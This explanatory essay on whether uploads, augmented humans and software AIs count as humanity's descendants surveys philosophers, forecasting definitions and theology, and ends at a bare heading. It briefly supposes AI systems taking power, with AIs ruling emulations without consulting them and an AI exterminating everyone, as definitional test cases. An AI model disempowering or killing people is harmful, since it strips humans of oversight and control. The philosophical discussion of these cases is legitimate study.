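# Whether augmented and uploaded humans count as humanity's descendants, and whether they would hold power in the long-run future

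## The beings at issue and the two questions about them

Humanity's descendants, in the ordinary sense, are the children of human parents, and their children in turn. Technology could complicate this by altering people before birth, connecting brains to computers, or one day copying a brain into software. AI companies also already build systems that do many of the things people do. Philosophers, economists and AI researchers disagree about which of these beings would count as humanity's descendants, and about how much influence they would have over the world.

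The debate concerns two broad classes of being. A human-derived mind results from altering, copying or continuing a particular human being or human embryo. A software AI is a system that engineers design or train without copying any individual brain.

### Four kinds of successor

A couple might create twenty embryos by in vitro fertilisation, and a clinic might read each embryo's genome to estimate how the child would fare on some trait, such as resistance to a disease or performance on intelligence tests. The couple would then choose the embryo with the best estimate. Alternatively, the clinic could edit the DNA of a single embryo. Either way, a woman gives birth, and the child grows up with an ordinary human body in an ordinary family. She may differ from her neighbours too little for anyone to notice. But if her descendants repeat the procedure for many generations, they may become unable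 to have children with people whose ancestors never used it.

Suppose a surgeon places electrodes in the brain of a forty-year-old engineer. The device reads signals from her neurons, passes them to a computer and feeds the results back, so that she can search an archive or send a design to a colleague without moving. After the operation she has the same memories, husband and unfinished projects. If the device raises her abilities beyond the usual human range, she is an augmented human, as the child from the clinic may be. An implant that only restores speech to a paralysed man does not make him one. The engineer's case is harder if, over thirty years, she replaces one failing region of her brain after another with hardware, until little of the original tissue remains.

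A brain emulation is a computer model of a particular brain, detailed enough to think and act as that brain would. For example, a dying man might let a laboratory preserve and scan his brain, then build a working model from the scan. The running program, called an emulation or upload, might ask for his wife by name and resume an argument they were having the week before. Finneron-Burns's *‘Humanity’* quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who describes a successful upload as keeping the original mind's memories, skills, values and consciousness. Emulating a human brain remains hypothetical. An emulation's operator could pause it, copy it or run it on faster hardware, none of which has been possible with a human being.

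The software AI is the most familiar of the four. A company gathers books, letters, lectures and computer code, adjusts the parameters of a large network until it can predict such material, and then trains it further to carry out tasks. The resulting system writes in human languages and can explain human jokes. Almost everything it can do comes from human culture, but it does not continue the life of any particular person.

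### Membership and power

The question of membership is whether the existence of each of these beings would amount to humanity continuing. The question of power is whether the beings that do count could still influence how society uses its resources and institutions, or would suffer disempowerment, the loss of that influence.

Uploaded humans could count as humanity's descendants without holding any power. Suppose that by 2150 every living person has chosen to become an emulation, and eight billion emulations lead pleasant lives on computers that software AIs own and maintain. The AIs write the laws and decide how much electricity the emulations receive, without consulting them. Someone who believes that people survive uploading would say that humanity continues in this scenario but has no power.

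If there are only AIs and no emulations, whether humanity's descendants hold power depends on who counts as a descendant. A person who counts a thoughtful, feeling AI may say that humanity both continues and rules, while a person who requires a human body will say that no descendants are left to hold power. So a forecast that "our descendants" will or will not govern the future has no definite meaning until its author says who the descendants are.

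Some writers combine the two questions. Sauchelli, in *Artificial Intelligence, Personal Ontology, and Existential Risks*, points to the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, who in *AI Survival Stories* (2025) use "not surviving" to cover extinction, near-extinction and loss of autonomy. The usage is defensible, because people who fear for humanity's future fear all three. But a probability that "humanity does not survive" then covers both a planet with no people and one where many people live comfortably but have no authority.

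Whether a being has moral or political standing is a separate question from whether it is one of humanity's descendants. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, consider a society in which humans share the world with digital minds, some of which might have grounds for claiming such standing. Sauchelli points out that some animals deserve moral recognition although they are not part of humanity, and allows that AI systems might deserve it on the same basis.

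### Four tests of membership

Disagreement about membership comes down largely to four tests.

On the human-body test, humanity lasts as long as there are living human organisms. Finneron-Burns defends a version that also requires reason, culture and flourishing. The child from the clinic and the engineer with her first implant both pass the human-body test, but an emulation fails it, however closely it resembles the man whose brain the laboratory scanned.

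A being passes the surviving-person test if it is a human person, whatever it is made of. Supporters of the test usually rely on psychological continuity, the chain of memories, intentions and character that links a person at one time with a person later. If such a chain can run from a brain to a computer, the emulation passes. The software AI fails, at least on the usual reading, because it does not continue anyone's life.

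Under the causal-descent test, only a being's origin matters. The broadest form of the test, which the philosopher David Roden calls wide descent, allows any mix of biological, cultural and technical causes. All four beings pass this broad form, including the software AI, because human engineers built it and trained it on material from human culture.

The character test is whether a being can feel, reason, care about others or live well, regardless of its origins. A software AI might therefore pass, and an augmented human might fail despite her human ancestry if her editors had removed her capacity for sympathy.

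Choosing among the tests is difficult because, as Sauchelli describes, theorists of AI risk want a conception of "us" that includes some changed descendants but excludes the AI systems they regard as dangerous. The body test excludes those systems, but it also excludes an engineer who has replaced her organs and most of her brain to survive in a ruined environment. The wide descent test includes too much, since an AI system that learned from our books and then killed everyone would still count as our descendant.

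### Where Bostrom, Ord and Greaves draw the line

The choice matters in practice because definitions of disaster depend on it. An existential catastrophe is, roughly, an event that destroys humanity or permanently removes most of the value its future could have had. The term "existential risk" in this sense seems to go back to a 2002 paper by Bostrom, according to the online explainer *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes*.

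Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) described threats that could bring about "our extinction" or ruin the potential of "Earth-originating intelligent life". These phrases differ in meaning, since "our" suggests the species. *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, an essay from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, finds the same shift in meaning elsewhere in the paper, where the thing in peril is "humankind as a whole". By 2013 Bostrom had chosen the broader meaning. In a passage that Finneron-Burns quotes, he sees no reason to think that the biological species concept tracks what we have reason to value. If people evolved or modified themselves until they could no longer interbreed with present-day *Homo sapiens*, he writes, that need not be a catastrophe and might be very desirable, depending on what they became.

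Emulations fit easily under "Earth-originating intelligent life", the phrase in Bostrom's definition of existential risk. A software AI that exterminates everyone is harder to classify. It is intelligent and originated on Earth, so if software can be life, Earth-originating intelligent life has not literally gone extinct. Bostrom's second clause addresses this case by including the permanent and drastic destruction of that life's potential for desirable development. Whether the definition covers the AI then depends on what counts as "desirable", which is mostly a matter of the AI's character rather than its descent.

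Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. In a passage of *The Precipice* (2020) that Finneron-Burns also quotes, he explains that he speaks of humanity because humans are the only beings we know of that respond to moral reasons. His term "humanity" also includes new kinds of beings, provided that they are moral agents and that we give rise to them. An emulation of a decent person would qualify. A software AI would qualify if it could weigh moral reasons and act on them, which requires more than intelligence.

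Another Oxford philosopher, Greaves (2023), gives the most careful treatment in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*. She starts by defining existential catastrophe as the extinction of the human species, then revises this definition for two reasons. First, humanity must end some day, at the latest with the heat death of the universe, so only premature extinction can be the concern. Second, she argues that the species as such should not be the focus, because continued evolution into a new species would not be a concern in itself. Even replacement by genetically enhanced posthumans or by AI need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view, provided that the newcomers have a high degree of sentience and high intelligence, the two properties that make humans special among Earth's animals.

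Greaves's repaired version is "the premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life". She includes "Earth-originating" to stop the happiness of unrelated aliens from cancelling the loss of everything that began on Earth, although the term looks like an ancestry requirement. An alien civilisation might flourish far away whatever happens here.

This version still misses futures in which people survive but fare terribly. Greaves lists a nuclear war that leaves a small population at subsistence level forever, a permanent worldwide tyranny, and climate change that lastingly shrinks the number of people the planet can support. She therefore considers defining an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of the value of humanity's future. She measures that value by how much would be lost if humanity went extinct immediately and painlessly.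 If an AI-assisted dictatorship seized the world, observers could not be sure that it would last, so they could not be sure that an existential catastrophe had happened. The same uncertainty applies to disempowerment, which is far worse if it is permanent. Greaves still thinks the definition is reasonable, but she worries that it is too broad. Helping somebody across the road would count as an existential catastrophe if an unforeseeable chain of events led from it to a permanent tyranny a century later. She finds that at least arguably a little strange, and next considers a definition based on expected value, which weighs each possible outcome by its probability.

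In a footnote to her paper, Greaves suggests that even if an AI without feelings took over and humanity died out, this need not be an existential catastrophe if the AI went on to create large numbers of other beings with very good lives. *Venn diagrams of existential, global, and suffering catastrophes*, an online essay, lists among bad outcomes a world in which we deliberately replace ourselves with something much less valuable, such as machines that cannot feel. The two positions are compatible because in both the loss comes from an absence of good lives, regardless of whether the machines descend from humans.

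Greaves claims only that a definition should not condemn replacement in advance, not that replacement would be fine. Her definition measures how much value a future holds, not who counts as humanity's descendants, and a future could hold a great deal of value in the lives of beings whom nobody would call descendants. Sauchelli instead takes "humanity", "we" and "us" to refer to the same things, on the ground that we care about humanity's survival partly because it is ours. Someone who shares that starting point will want to know more about a successor than whether it is intelligent and happy.

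### How forecasting questions fix an answer

People who run forecasting contests need a more precise boundary than philosophers do, because they have to declare a winner. On Metaculus, a website that collects probability estimates from volunteers, the user jzima (2017) posted the question *Will humans go extinct before 2100?* By November 2025, about 1,700 people had made forecasts, and their combined estimate was 1%.

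*Fixed typos* (NunoSempere, 2021), an update to a collection of published forecasts, records how the question defined a human in March 2021. A biological creature counts as human if an unbroken chain of live births from mothers links it to the people of about the year 2000, or if it could produce viable offspring with them. The definition explicitly excludes AIs, "ems" (emulations), and "genetically engineered beings of a different species brought up in artificial wombs".

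The wording covers more engineered people than that last phrase suggests. The child from the clinic counts because a woman gave birth to her, and her remote descendants count too, however heavily edited, as long as every generation is born the same way. A child from an artificial womb also counts if he could have children with a person of the year 2000. Someone who meets neither condition does not count. The engineer with the implant counts while she remains a biological creature, though the wording doesn't specify how much of her may be hardware. The question also concerns only humans living on Earth, so it would resolve as extinction if everyone had moved to Mars. Greaves rules out that result because physical location has no moral importance of its own.

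If everybody had happily uploaded by 2099, humanity would therefore count as extinct on Metaculus, while Bostrom might consider it a triumph. The difference hardly matters when the estimate is as low as 1%, because that figure has to cover both mass uploading and mass death, but it matters more over longer periods. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with 80 experts and 89 "superforecasters", people with strong records on short-range predictions. Bridget Williams, writing with the institute, reports that the organisers adapted the Metaculus definition and also counted any creature that at least half of a hypothetical panel of 100 biology professors would identify as *Homo*. That might admit an odd-looking person from an artificial womb, but not an emulation, because the definition still covers only biological creatures.

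Under those rules, the median superforecaster put human extinction in the year 15,000 and the median expert in 6261. Williams lists the emergence of post-human beings among the points on which participants disagreed. This makes the medians hard to interpret, because a forecaster who expected a plague to kill everyone in 2400 would have entered the same date as one who expected everyone to move willingly into computers that year.

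The tournament also had questions about extinction by 2100, to which the median expert gave 6% and the median superforecaster 1%, according to *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. *The Extinction Tournament*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, explains that "extinction" there meant a population below 5,000. If 4,000 people survived, humanity would therefore count as extinct in the tournament but not on Metaculus.

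Two markets on Manifold, a site where users bet play money, have opposite rules on whether uploaded humans count as humanity. A commenter on one, about whether humanity will go extinct, observed that it would resolve as YES if everyone uploaded, because its criteria specify biological humans. The other, *If humanity survives to 2100, what will experts believe was the correct...*, includes in humanity "any non-biological successors that biological humans voluntarily turned into". The word "voluntarily" adds a condition that Bostrom, Ord and Greaves leave out of their definitions. Under this rule, people who chose to upload would still count as humanity, but copies of people uploaded by force might not, even if the copies were exact.

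## The view that humanity ends when human bodies are gone

Metaculus counts a world of happy uploads as one where humans are extinct, and some philosophers and theologians agree. They hold that humanity ends when no living human bodies remain, no matter how many minds exist or how well they live.

This view matches how people already talk about other species. The dodo died out when the last dodo died, and a perfect simulation of one would not bring it back. Insisting on living bodies is also cautious, because nobody knows whether an emulation would be conscious. If everyone uploaded on the assumption that it would be, and that was wrong, only machines that feel nothing might remain, and no one could correct the mistake.

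### Three futures in which bodies survive

Finneron-Burns gives the most careful defence of the view. She first argues that living human bodies are not enough for humanity to continue. She tests a dictionary's definition of humanity as all living human beings taken together against three imagined futures in which people go on living.

Last Man Standing begins with a catastrophe that kills almost everyone. The survivors, perhaps one man and one woman, can feed themselves and have children but cannot rebuild the population. Humanity still exists by the dictionary definition. A classical utilitarian, who adds up the happiness in each outcome, would prefer a few happy lives to none. Finneron-Burns doubts that people who work to prevent extinction would take much comfort in these survivors, and she concludes that humanity has ended in this case.

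In the Stupid Virus thought experiment, an infection spreads across the Earth and destroys people's ability to reason. Their bodies live on, but they have no complex language and make no art or scientific discoveries. Many people regret the loss of any species, but most seem to think that losing ours would be uniquely bad. Finneron-Burns attributes this to the abilities the virus would destroy, not to anything inherently better about *Homo sapiens*. She cites the philosopher Derek Parfit's description of people who think the worst thing about extinction would be the lost progress in science, art and justice. These people would have no reason to prefer the virus to extinction.

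In the Hell on Earth scenario, people keep their minds but all lead wretched lives, perhaps because the climate has collapsed or a totalitarian government rules the planet. If humanity is only the set of living humans, extinction might then be a mercy, since it would end the suffering and prevent more. Finneron-Burns suspects that most people would not say humanity had survived in this scenario.

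The cases show that living bodies do not guarantee what people want from survival, but it is less clear that humanity has ended in all of them. Finneron-Burns notices an ambiguity in the work of Johann Frick, a philosopher who argues that humanity is valuable for its own sake and that we have reason to keep it flourishing. Flourishing might be part of what humanity is, or only what makes humanity worth preserving. Her cases fit either reading. A prisoner in Hell on Earth may hope that her grandchildren will overthrow the government. If flourishing is part of what humanity is, their success would bring humanity back from extinction. It seems more natural to say that humanity survived the tyranny in a terrible state.

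### Why bodies are still necessary

If bodies without reason or culture do not amount to humanity, one might define humanity by reason and culture alone. Finneron-Burns works out what this definition would imply if everyone uploaded into machines that went on reasoning, making discoveries and feeling emotions. The machines would never catch a disease and would probably have more leisure than we do. Humanity would continue under this definition without any members of *Homo sapiens*, and conscious AI systems that had never been human would count as humanity just as much as uploads would.

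She also points out that our species will almost certainly die out eventually. If only reason, culture and flourishing matter, as such a definition implies, people might do better to build their replacements in good time than to delay extinction. The philosopher Derek Shiller goes further and argues that we should engineer our own extinction once artificial beings could make better use of the resources.

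Finneron-Burns expects many people to object that they want these good things to happen in human bodies. She thinks they need to explain why bodies matter, and she finds an explanation in the work of the British philosopher Bernard Williams, who distinguished what matters from the point of view of the cosmos from what matters to us. Whether a woman, a robot or an alien composes a symphony makes no difference from the cosmic point of view, but it may matter to us that a human being does it, because we feel a kinship with other humans. Finneron-Burns therefore defines humanity as "human bodies with reason, culture, and flourishing". By this definition, humanity would be extinct if uploads replaced everyone, even if the uploads could do everything that people can do.

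Williams developed the distinction in "The Human Prejudice", a lecture published as an essay in 2006, after his death. He was responding to the charge that favouring human beings is a prejudice like racism or sexism. According to a summary in the University of Oregon's *The Human Prejudice*, he said that the charge rests on "a deep misconception" that involves projecting human attitudes onto the universe. The critic looks for some fact that makes humans more important than other beings from the impartial point of view of the universe, finds none, and concludes that the preference is arbitrary. Williams's answer, as Finneron-Burns uses it, is that the preference was never meant to be justified from that point of view, and that nothing else we care about is justified from it either.

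In *Rethinking the Value of Humanity*, a review of a collection of philosophical essays, MacLean (2025) describes a case in which aliens are about to eliminate us but promise to preserve the best of what we have made. MacLean writes that we might be somewhat consoled and still be sad that the human connection to those things would be lost. A definition of humanity based only on achievements cannot account for that sadness. However, the aliens were never human. If a composer's emulation kept her memories and went on writing to her daughter, the daughter might think the human connection had survived. The case is therefore better evidence against replacement by software AI than against replacement by uploads.

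Finneron-Burns also draws a stronger conclusion than kinship can support. On her account, a future of intelligent life without humans is no better than human extinction. But people who care most about their own kind can still prefer some alternatives to others. A farmer who wants his children to inherit his land may still prefer, if they cannot, to leave it to a neighbour's children rather than let it go to ruin. Similarly, someone could agree that uploading everyone would end humanity and still think it much better than an empty planet.

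### Whether kinship is a good enough reason

Sauchelli is not persuaded that our feeling for human bodies should shape the definition at all. He thinks kinship should guide practical choices, such as choices between policies, only if there is a sufficiently strong reason for it to matter to us. Suppose a health minister must decide whether to fund uploading for patients whom no medicine can save. The public's attachment to bodies might explain why voters would object, but it would not establish whether they were right. Many people have also felt a special kinship with their own race or nation, and the feeling did not justify the laws they based on it.

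A defender can reply that Sauchelli relies on partiality too, since he cares about existential risk partly because the survival at stake is ours. He therefore cannot object to caring about our own kind as such. He and Finneron-Burns disagree about whether "our own kind" means creatures with bodies like ours or minds like ours, and Williams's distinction does not settle that. A widow who talked every evening with her husband's emulation would probably feel closer to it than to most people with bodies. If enough people came to feel as she did, an argument from kinship would start to favour counting uploads.

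Bostrom objects to relying on the species at all, because the ability to interbreed does not correspond to what we have reason to value. Finneron-Burns concedes much of this, because in the Stupid Virus case the species survives but everything valuable about it disappears. She also notes in a footnote that *Homo sapiens* might end by evolving into another species of *Homo*, and presumes that most scholars of existential risk would see nothing especially bad in that. Yet a strict reading of her definition would count this as extinction, even if every child in the line closely resembled its parents.

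The obvious way to repair the view is to require a living body rather than membership in the species. Sauchelli sketches a version of this without endorsing it. "Us" would cover *Homo sapiens* and any biological organism with the right relation to it, which might mean shared ancestry together with traits such as language, tool use and complex social organisation. This would include the remote descendants of the child from the clinic but exclude emulations. Bostrom's point about interbreeding is not an objection to this version, because a creature that cannot have children with us may still have a living body.

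Sauchelli then presents a harder case, in which the environment deteriorates so suddenly that people can survive only by replacing nearly everything below the upper brain with non-biological parts. Animalism, the view that each of us is a living organism, implies that this operation would drive humanity extinct, because too little of the organism's internal organisation would carry over. It also implies that if the patients later returned to biological bodies, humanity would exist again, and its members would remember living through its extinction. Sauchelli suspects that many people who worry about existential risk would not call the operation extinction. Someone who thinks humanity requires human bodies could reply that a living human brain is enough of a body. But people usually single out the brain because it does the thinking, so this reply concedes much of the argument to those who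 define us by our minds.

### Agar's argument from the values of a species

In his book *Humanity's End* (2010), the philosopher Nicholas Agar argues against what he calls radical enhancement. *Thoughts about our species' future* (2010), his article summarising the book, defines this as raising people's abilities far beyond what humans can currently reach. Agar does not object to parents wanting a healthier or somewhat cleverer child. Bronstein (2010) notes in *Book review* that an earlier book of Agar's defended parents' freedom to use reproductive technology.

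Agar first needs to distinguish humans from posthumans. According to Bronstein, he defines a species as a group whose members are normally able to reproduce with one another and want to do so. A posthuman is therefore someone who normally can't reproduce with humans or doesn't want to. Agar thinks that uploading, extreme life extension and some kinds of inherited genetic change could each make people posthuman.

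Agar then argues that crossing the barrier would be a loss. He relies on what he calls species-relativism, the claim that members of one species may properly value experiences and ways of living that have no value for members of another. Danaher (2011), in *The Species-Relativist Argument*, reconstructs the reasoning and adds a premise that Agar leaves unstated: people should pursue what promotes or honours their own values and avoid what does not. In his reconstruction, radical enhancement may create beings outside our species, whose experiences may therefore lack value for us, so we should not pursue radical enhancement.

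Agar observes in *Letter from Agar to Danaher on latest IEET articles* that many of the things that matter most to us assume human-level capacities. We read Jane Austen for what she tells us about human beings, and we value distinctively human ways of relating to the people closest to us. A mind a thousand times quicker than ours might find Austen's plots no more absorbing than we find noughts and crosses. In the book he considers people who no longer age. Someone with a thousand healthy years ahead has so much to lose in a car crash that she may stop driving to see her friends, and soon give up much of what made those years worth having. Bronstein similarly points out that although we are closely related to chimpanzees, few of us share their enjoyment of picking lice out of each other's hair.

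Since the argument concerns only what *may* happen, Danaher asks why a possible loss should outweigh the likely gains. Agar appeals to the precautionary principle, the idea that even a small chance of a very bad result can justify avoiding an action. He puts the burden of proof on those who want radical enhancement. Drawing on an analysis by the philosopher Neil Manson, Danaher replies that the principle is only a template. Its user has to specify how bad the outcome must be, how good the evidence for it must be, and what remedy follows. Different choices lead to very different policies. The principle would forbid a great deal if any chance of losing Jane Austen were enough to trigger it, but might forbid nothing yet if it required strong evidence.

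Danaher also asks why people could not adopt the posthuman point of view, from which the new life would seem valuable. Agar answers that the boundary between species is more likely to matter morally than the boundary between cultures, although he accepts that different species may share some experiences, such as pain. In the exchange that led to the letter, Danaher suggested that people might change gradually, so that no generation would face a life it found alien. Agar's point about identity partly answers this, because although gradual change may spare everyone a shock, the life it leads to is still less valuable to us, who are now deciding whether to begin.

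This gives Agar grounds for preferring our current way of living, but hardly for prohibiting enhancement. Davies's *Enhancement and the Conservative Bias* discusses him in connection with evaluative conservatism, the idea that we should have some preference for the values in our current way of living even if enhancement promises significant goods. Many people feel this way about an old house that they would not exchange for a slightly better one. They might still move if doing so would save their daughter's life, and ending ageing or dementia would be a gain on that scale.

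### Whether reproduction can mark the boundary

Agar's boundary also has problems. Bronstein points out that if most reproduction takes place in a petri dish, the idea of a species may become somewhat obsolete, because we can imagine laboratories creating chimeras, organisms that combine material from different species. In *The Disconnection Thesis*, Roden (2013) gives cloning and genes from other species as reasons not to trace our successors by biological descent alone. Two people who could never conceive together might still have a child if a clinic assembled an embryo with genes from both.

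If Agar counts reproduction that relies on such help, a sufficiently skilled clinic could overcome almost any genetic barrier, and some radically enhanced people would never become posthuman. If he counts only unaided reproduction, a minor rearrangement of chromosomes could create a new species whose members thought and felt exactly as we do.

The requirement that members *want* to reproduce with one another helps a little, since a vastly more intelligent woman might not want to start a family with an ordinary man, even if they could have children together. But people in a rigid caste society may also find marriage outside their caste unthinkable, and nobody concludes that the castes are different species. The word "normally" in the definition may exclude some of these cases, though Agar would need to explain what counts as normal in a society that has kept its castes apart for centuries.

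Bronstein, following the philosopher Michael Goldman, suggests defining a species as a group engaged in a common act of social reproduction. Presumably this means raising children and passing on a way of life. Humans do not share that work with chimpanzees, and might not share it with posthumans. This revised definition preserves Agar's claim about values and makes gene transfer irrelevant. It also weakens the case that humanity depends on human bodies, because an emulation that helped to bring up its grandchildren would take part in social reproduction, while a hermit with an ordinary body might not.

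Agar's argument may not need an exact boundary, since his examples depend on what people can do and care about, not on fertility. Without one, he would have to give up the claim that posthumans are outside humanity because they belong to another species, but he could still make the more modest claim that their lives might lack things we value.

He also answers the charge of speciesism. According to Bronstein, he says that racism and sexism harm people who already exist, whereas a preference against creating posthumans is "mere existential prejudice" about beings who are still theoretical. This is a reasonable defence of not creating them, but it would fail once the first emulation was running, because the prejudice could then harm someone who exists.

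### Torres's charge of planned extinction

Émile Torres, a philosopher and historian who studies existential threats, thinks that replacing our species already has powerful supporters. *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity* (Torres, 2025) describes two ways to do away with biology. People could turn themselves into digital beings, or companies could build autonomous AIs that take our place. Torres classes both as "pro-extinctionism", along with plans to turn people into a new biological species.

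The charge depends on a distinction between terminal extinction, in which our species dies out, and final extinction, in which it dies out without leaving successors. According to Torres, people who hope for a digital future care only about preventing final extinction, yet they can say that they oppose "human extinction" because they define "humanity" to include any posthuman descendants. An audience that takes "human" to mean *Homo sapiens* then approves of a programme that would end the species.

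The complaint about language has some merit, because on Bostrom's definition our species could disappear next year without humanity going extinct, and few listeners would guess that from the word "humanity". But Bostrom and Ord both state their definitions in print, so it seems unfair of Torres to call the practice a "trick". Torres's claim that most people equate humanity with the species is plausible, but the article offers no survey to support it.

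The label also covers people with very different aims. Torres's examples include the investor Peter Thiel, who hesitated when an interviewer asked whether the human race should survive, then said yes. Thiel wants an immortal, transformed body and says he does not want to be a computer program. Torres also discusses Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who signed up with the start-up Nectome to have his brain preserved for uploading. That arrangement does not involve anyone else disappearing, whereas Shiller argues for deliberately ending the species.

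Even so, our species could end without anyone planning it, if eight billion people each decided that uploading was the best way to avoid their own death. Torres thinks that each of them would be making a mistake, because a self, unlike a program, cannot have two copies, so the upload would be someone else. Torres's charge does not depend on this, since the species would be extinct even if every person survived as an upload. Finneron-Burns notes that the good of humanity and the good of individual humans can conflict. Her example is climate change, where people alive today might have to give up comforts to prolong humanity's existence. The sacrifice could be far greater with uploading, because some people might have to refuse a chance to go on living in order to keep humanity going in her sense.

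### A religious defence of the given body

Catholic theology offers a reason for valuing the human body that does not depend on how people feel about it. The International Theological Commission, a group of theologians working under the Vatican's doctrinal office, gives this reason in *Quo Vadis, Humanitas?* (2026), which Pope Leo XIV approved for publication. The document describes being human as a gift that we neither construct nor acquire. People shape their own lives, but they start from something they have received. The Commission therefore objects to the ambition to redesign human nature, and holds that no "substitution or suppression of the human" can resolve the tensions of human life.

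The Commission distinguishes transhumanism from posthumanism. It describes transhumanism as the belief that people can and should use technology to overcome their biological limits, including ageing and death. It calls the quest for technological immortality naive and arrogant. Posthumanists in the strict sense deny that any human form is worth preserving and treat the boundary between people and machines as fluid. The Commission considers this a form of escapism that begins by devaluing the human.

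The Commission does not condemn the wish to surpass ourselves, which it considers part of human nature. In the Christian sense, people become more than human through union with God while remaining human. The Commission rejects attempts to surpass the human by replacing it, and suspects that the search for a superhuman condition may end in a "subhuman" one. It makes a related point about artificial general intelligence. Human intelligence operates in a body and in a particular situation, and people pass on knowledge of how to live from one generation to the next. The Commission believes that transhumanist dreams rely on a kind of knowledge that dispenses with all this, and that such knowledge threatens the true good of humanity. This objection fits software AI more closely than uploads, which would at least begin with memories of having had a body and a family.

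The Commission also objects to altering people without claiming that altered people would fall outside humanity. If dignity is a gift that does not depend on anyone's design, the child from the clinic presumably has it in full, whatever her parents did to her genome. Agar's reproductive test might exclude her distant descendants, but the Commission's reasoning gives no obvious reason to exclude them.

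On this view, the human body matters because God gave it, and it would still matter if everyone stopped caring about it. This meets Sauchelli's demand for a reason behind kinship, but only for people who share the belief. Finneron-Burns's argument doesn't rely on theology, but it does depend on people continuing to feel that creatures with human bodies are their own kind.

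## The view that humanity continues wherever human persons survive

The transhumanists whose hopes the Commission calls naive usually have a different idea of what a person is. They think each of us is a mind, and that the body matters because it keeps the mind going and lets it act. If a computer could do the same, someone who moved into one would still be alive. On this view, a planet of happy uploads is full of human persons, so humanity has not ended there.

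The idea is much older than computers. The lecture *Psychology and Fission* opens with a case from the philosopher John Locke, in which a prince's soul enters a cobbler's body, bringing the memory of the prince's life. Locke thought everyone could see that this man would be the prince. Modern philosophers prefer to imagine brain transplants. According to Sauchelli, many people believe that if the patient's mind went with the brain, the patient would have a new body.

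Psychological continuity theories differ over which mental states must carry over, how many, and by what causal route. The route matters most for uploading. A theory that requires the same brain throughout rules out surviving an upload, while one that requires only an unbroken chain of causes may allow it. In such a chain, an emulation would remember a wedding because the wedding changed the person's brain and a scanner recorded the change.

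Hayworth (2010), in *Killed by bad philosophy*, argues that preserving a brain and later uploading it is a cure for death. He asks the reader to imagine learning that they have an aneurysm that is about to burst and is too deep for ordinary surgery. Transhumanists do not always call the result of uploading human. *The Personal Identity Dilemma for Transhumanism* (2024) uses a transhumanist definition of posthumans as beings "no longer unambiguously human by our current standards". But someone can call an upload posthuman and still think that a human person has survived.

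### Whether an emulation would be conscious

A person would not survive as an emulation that felt nothing, however well it imitated them. The philosopher Chalmers (2014) therefore begins *Mind Uploading* with consciousness. Biological theorists hold that only living things can be conscious. Functionalists hold that consciousness depends on how a system's parts affect one another, whatever those parts are made of. Chalmers leans towards functionalism. He says that nobody knows how silicon could produce experience, but that we don't understand how neurons do it either.

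In his main argument, he imagines tiny robots entering a woman's brain. Each robot attaches to one neuron, learns how that neuron responds to its neighbours, and then takes its place. Because each replacement sends the same signals as the original, the woman goes on talking and behaving exactly as she would have. By the time she has no neurons left, her consciousness must have vanished suddenly, faded gradually or stayed throughout.

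If her consciousness vanished suddenly, one replacement must have made the difference. But the robots could have replaced that component piece by piece, and the same question would arise about the pieces. So either her consciousness fades gradually, or it goes from a full mental life to nothing when a single neuron, or something even smaller, is replaced. Chalmers finds the second possibility extremely unlikely.

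If her consciousness faded, at some stage she might see only in black and white while praising the red of a tomato and sincerely insisting that nothing had changed. She would be badly wrong about her own experience, even though every part of her brain was doing its usual job. Chalmers finds this implausible too, and concludes that her consciousness most likely stays. He notes that a simulated rainstorm is not wet, but a simulated computer really is a computer. If he is right, simulated consciousness is likewise real consciousness.

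The argument assumes that a computer can reproduce everything relevant that a neuron does, which Chalmers grants for the sake of discussion. It also makes fading look strange without proving it impossible. Some patients who go blind after a stroke insist that they can see, so people can be sincerely wrong about their own experience. But brain damage explains their mistake, and nothing comparable would explain the woman's.

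Chalmers predicts that most people will stop worrying once they have friends with partly artificial brains who behave normally. This forecast seems right, but people's lack of worry would be poor evidence that these friends are conscious, because the replacements guarantee normal behavior whether or not the friends feel anything.

### The argument from gradual replacement

Even a conscious emulation might not be the same person as the original. If Chalmers had a twin who matched him molecule for molecule, the twin would have the same kinds of experience, but Chalmers would still die if someone killed him and spared the twin. The right brain organisation is therefore not enough to make someone the same person.

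To argue that a person could nevertheless survive uploading, Chalmers imagines a man called Dave. Each month, surgeons replace 1% of Dave's brain with a circuit that works in the same way, until after 100 months none of the original is left. The argument has two premises:

1. After each replacement, the patient is the same person as he was the month before.
2. If that is true of every replacement, the patient at the end is Dave.

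The second premise follows from the logic of identity, since if *a* is *b* and *b* is *c*, then *a* is *c*. A critic therefore has to reject the first premise and say that one month's operation killed Dave. Chalmers can then shrink the steps until the critic has to say that replacing a single neuron was fatal. Neurons die in everyone's brain, and nobody thinks that losing a neuron might turn someone into a different person.

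The critic can answer that the argument is like claiming that nobody goes bald because losing one hair never makes a man bald. Perhaps survival comes in degrees, and Dave is mostly still there after ten months and mostly gone after ninety. Chalmers replies that the ordinary replacement of matter in our brains might then be slowly killing us too. A living brain renews its own matter and remains a brain, whereas Dave's becomes hardware, so the comparison is not quite fair. But that difference counts against Dave's survival only if survival depends on biology, which is the point in dispute.

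Chalmers has another argument for the case in which Dave stays awake throughout the operation. He argues that replacing a few neurons does not interrupt Dave's consciousness from one moment to the next, so it is continuous throughout. This continuity makes it a single stream of consciousness, and if there is a single stream, the original person survives. Chalmers considers continuity of this kind an extremely strong reason to say that a person has continued.

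Chalmers then imagines a faster operation. If Dave can survive a replacement that lasts years, he can presumably survive one that lasts hours, then minutes, then seconds. At the limit, a machine destroys the whole brain and starts the emulation at once. Chalmers finds it hard to see a difference in principle between a few seconds and an instant, so this may be survival too. But someone who is sure that instant replacement is death can reason in the other direction and conclude that gradual replacement is a slower death.

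Chalmers thinks the best reply for a pessimist about instant uploading is that the intermediate stages matter. A ship whose owner replaces its planks over many years plausibly remains the same ship, while a duplicate built from scratch does not. He is reasonably confident that people could survive gradual uploading, but he would hesitate before letting anyone destroy his brain and run a copy.

That hesitation is important because his strongest argument does not cover the destructive method, which he reports many people expect to be feasible first. In this method, a laboratory would freeze a brain, examine it layer by layer, record the neurons and their connections, and build a model.

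### The reply that we are animals

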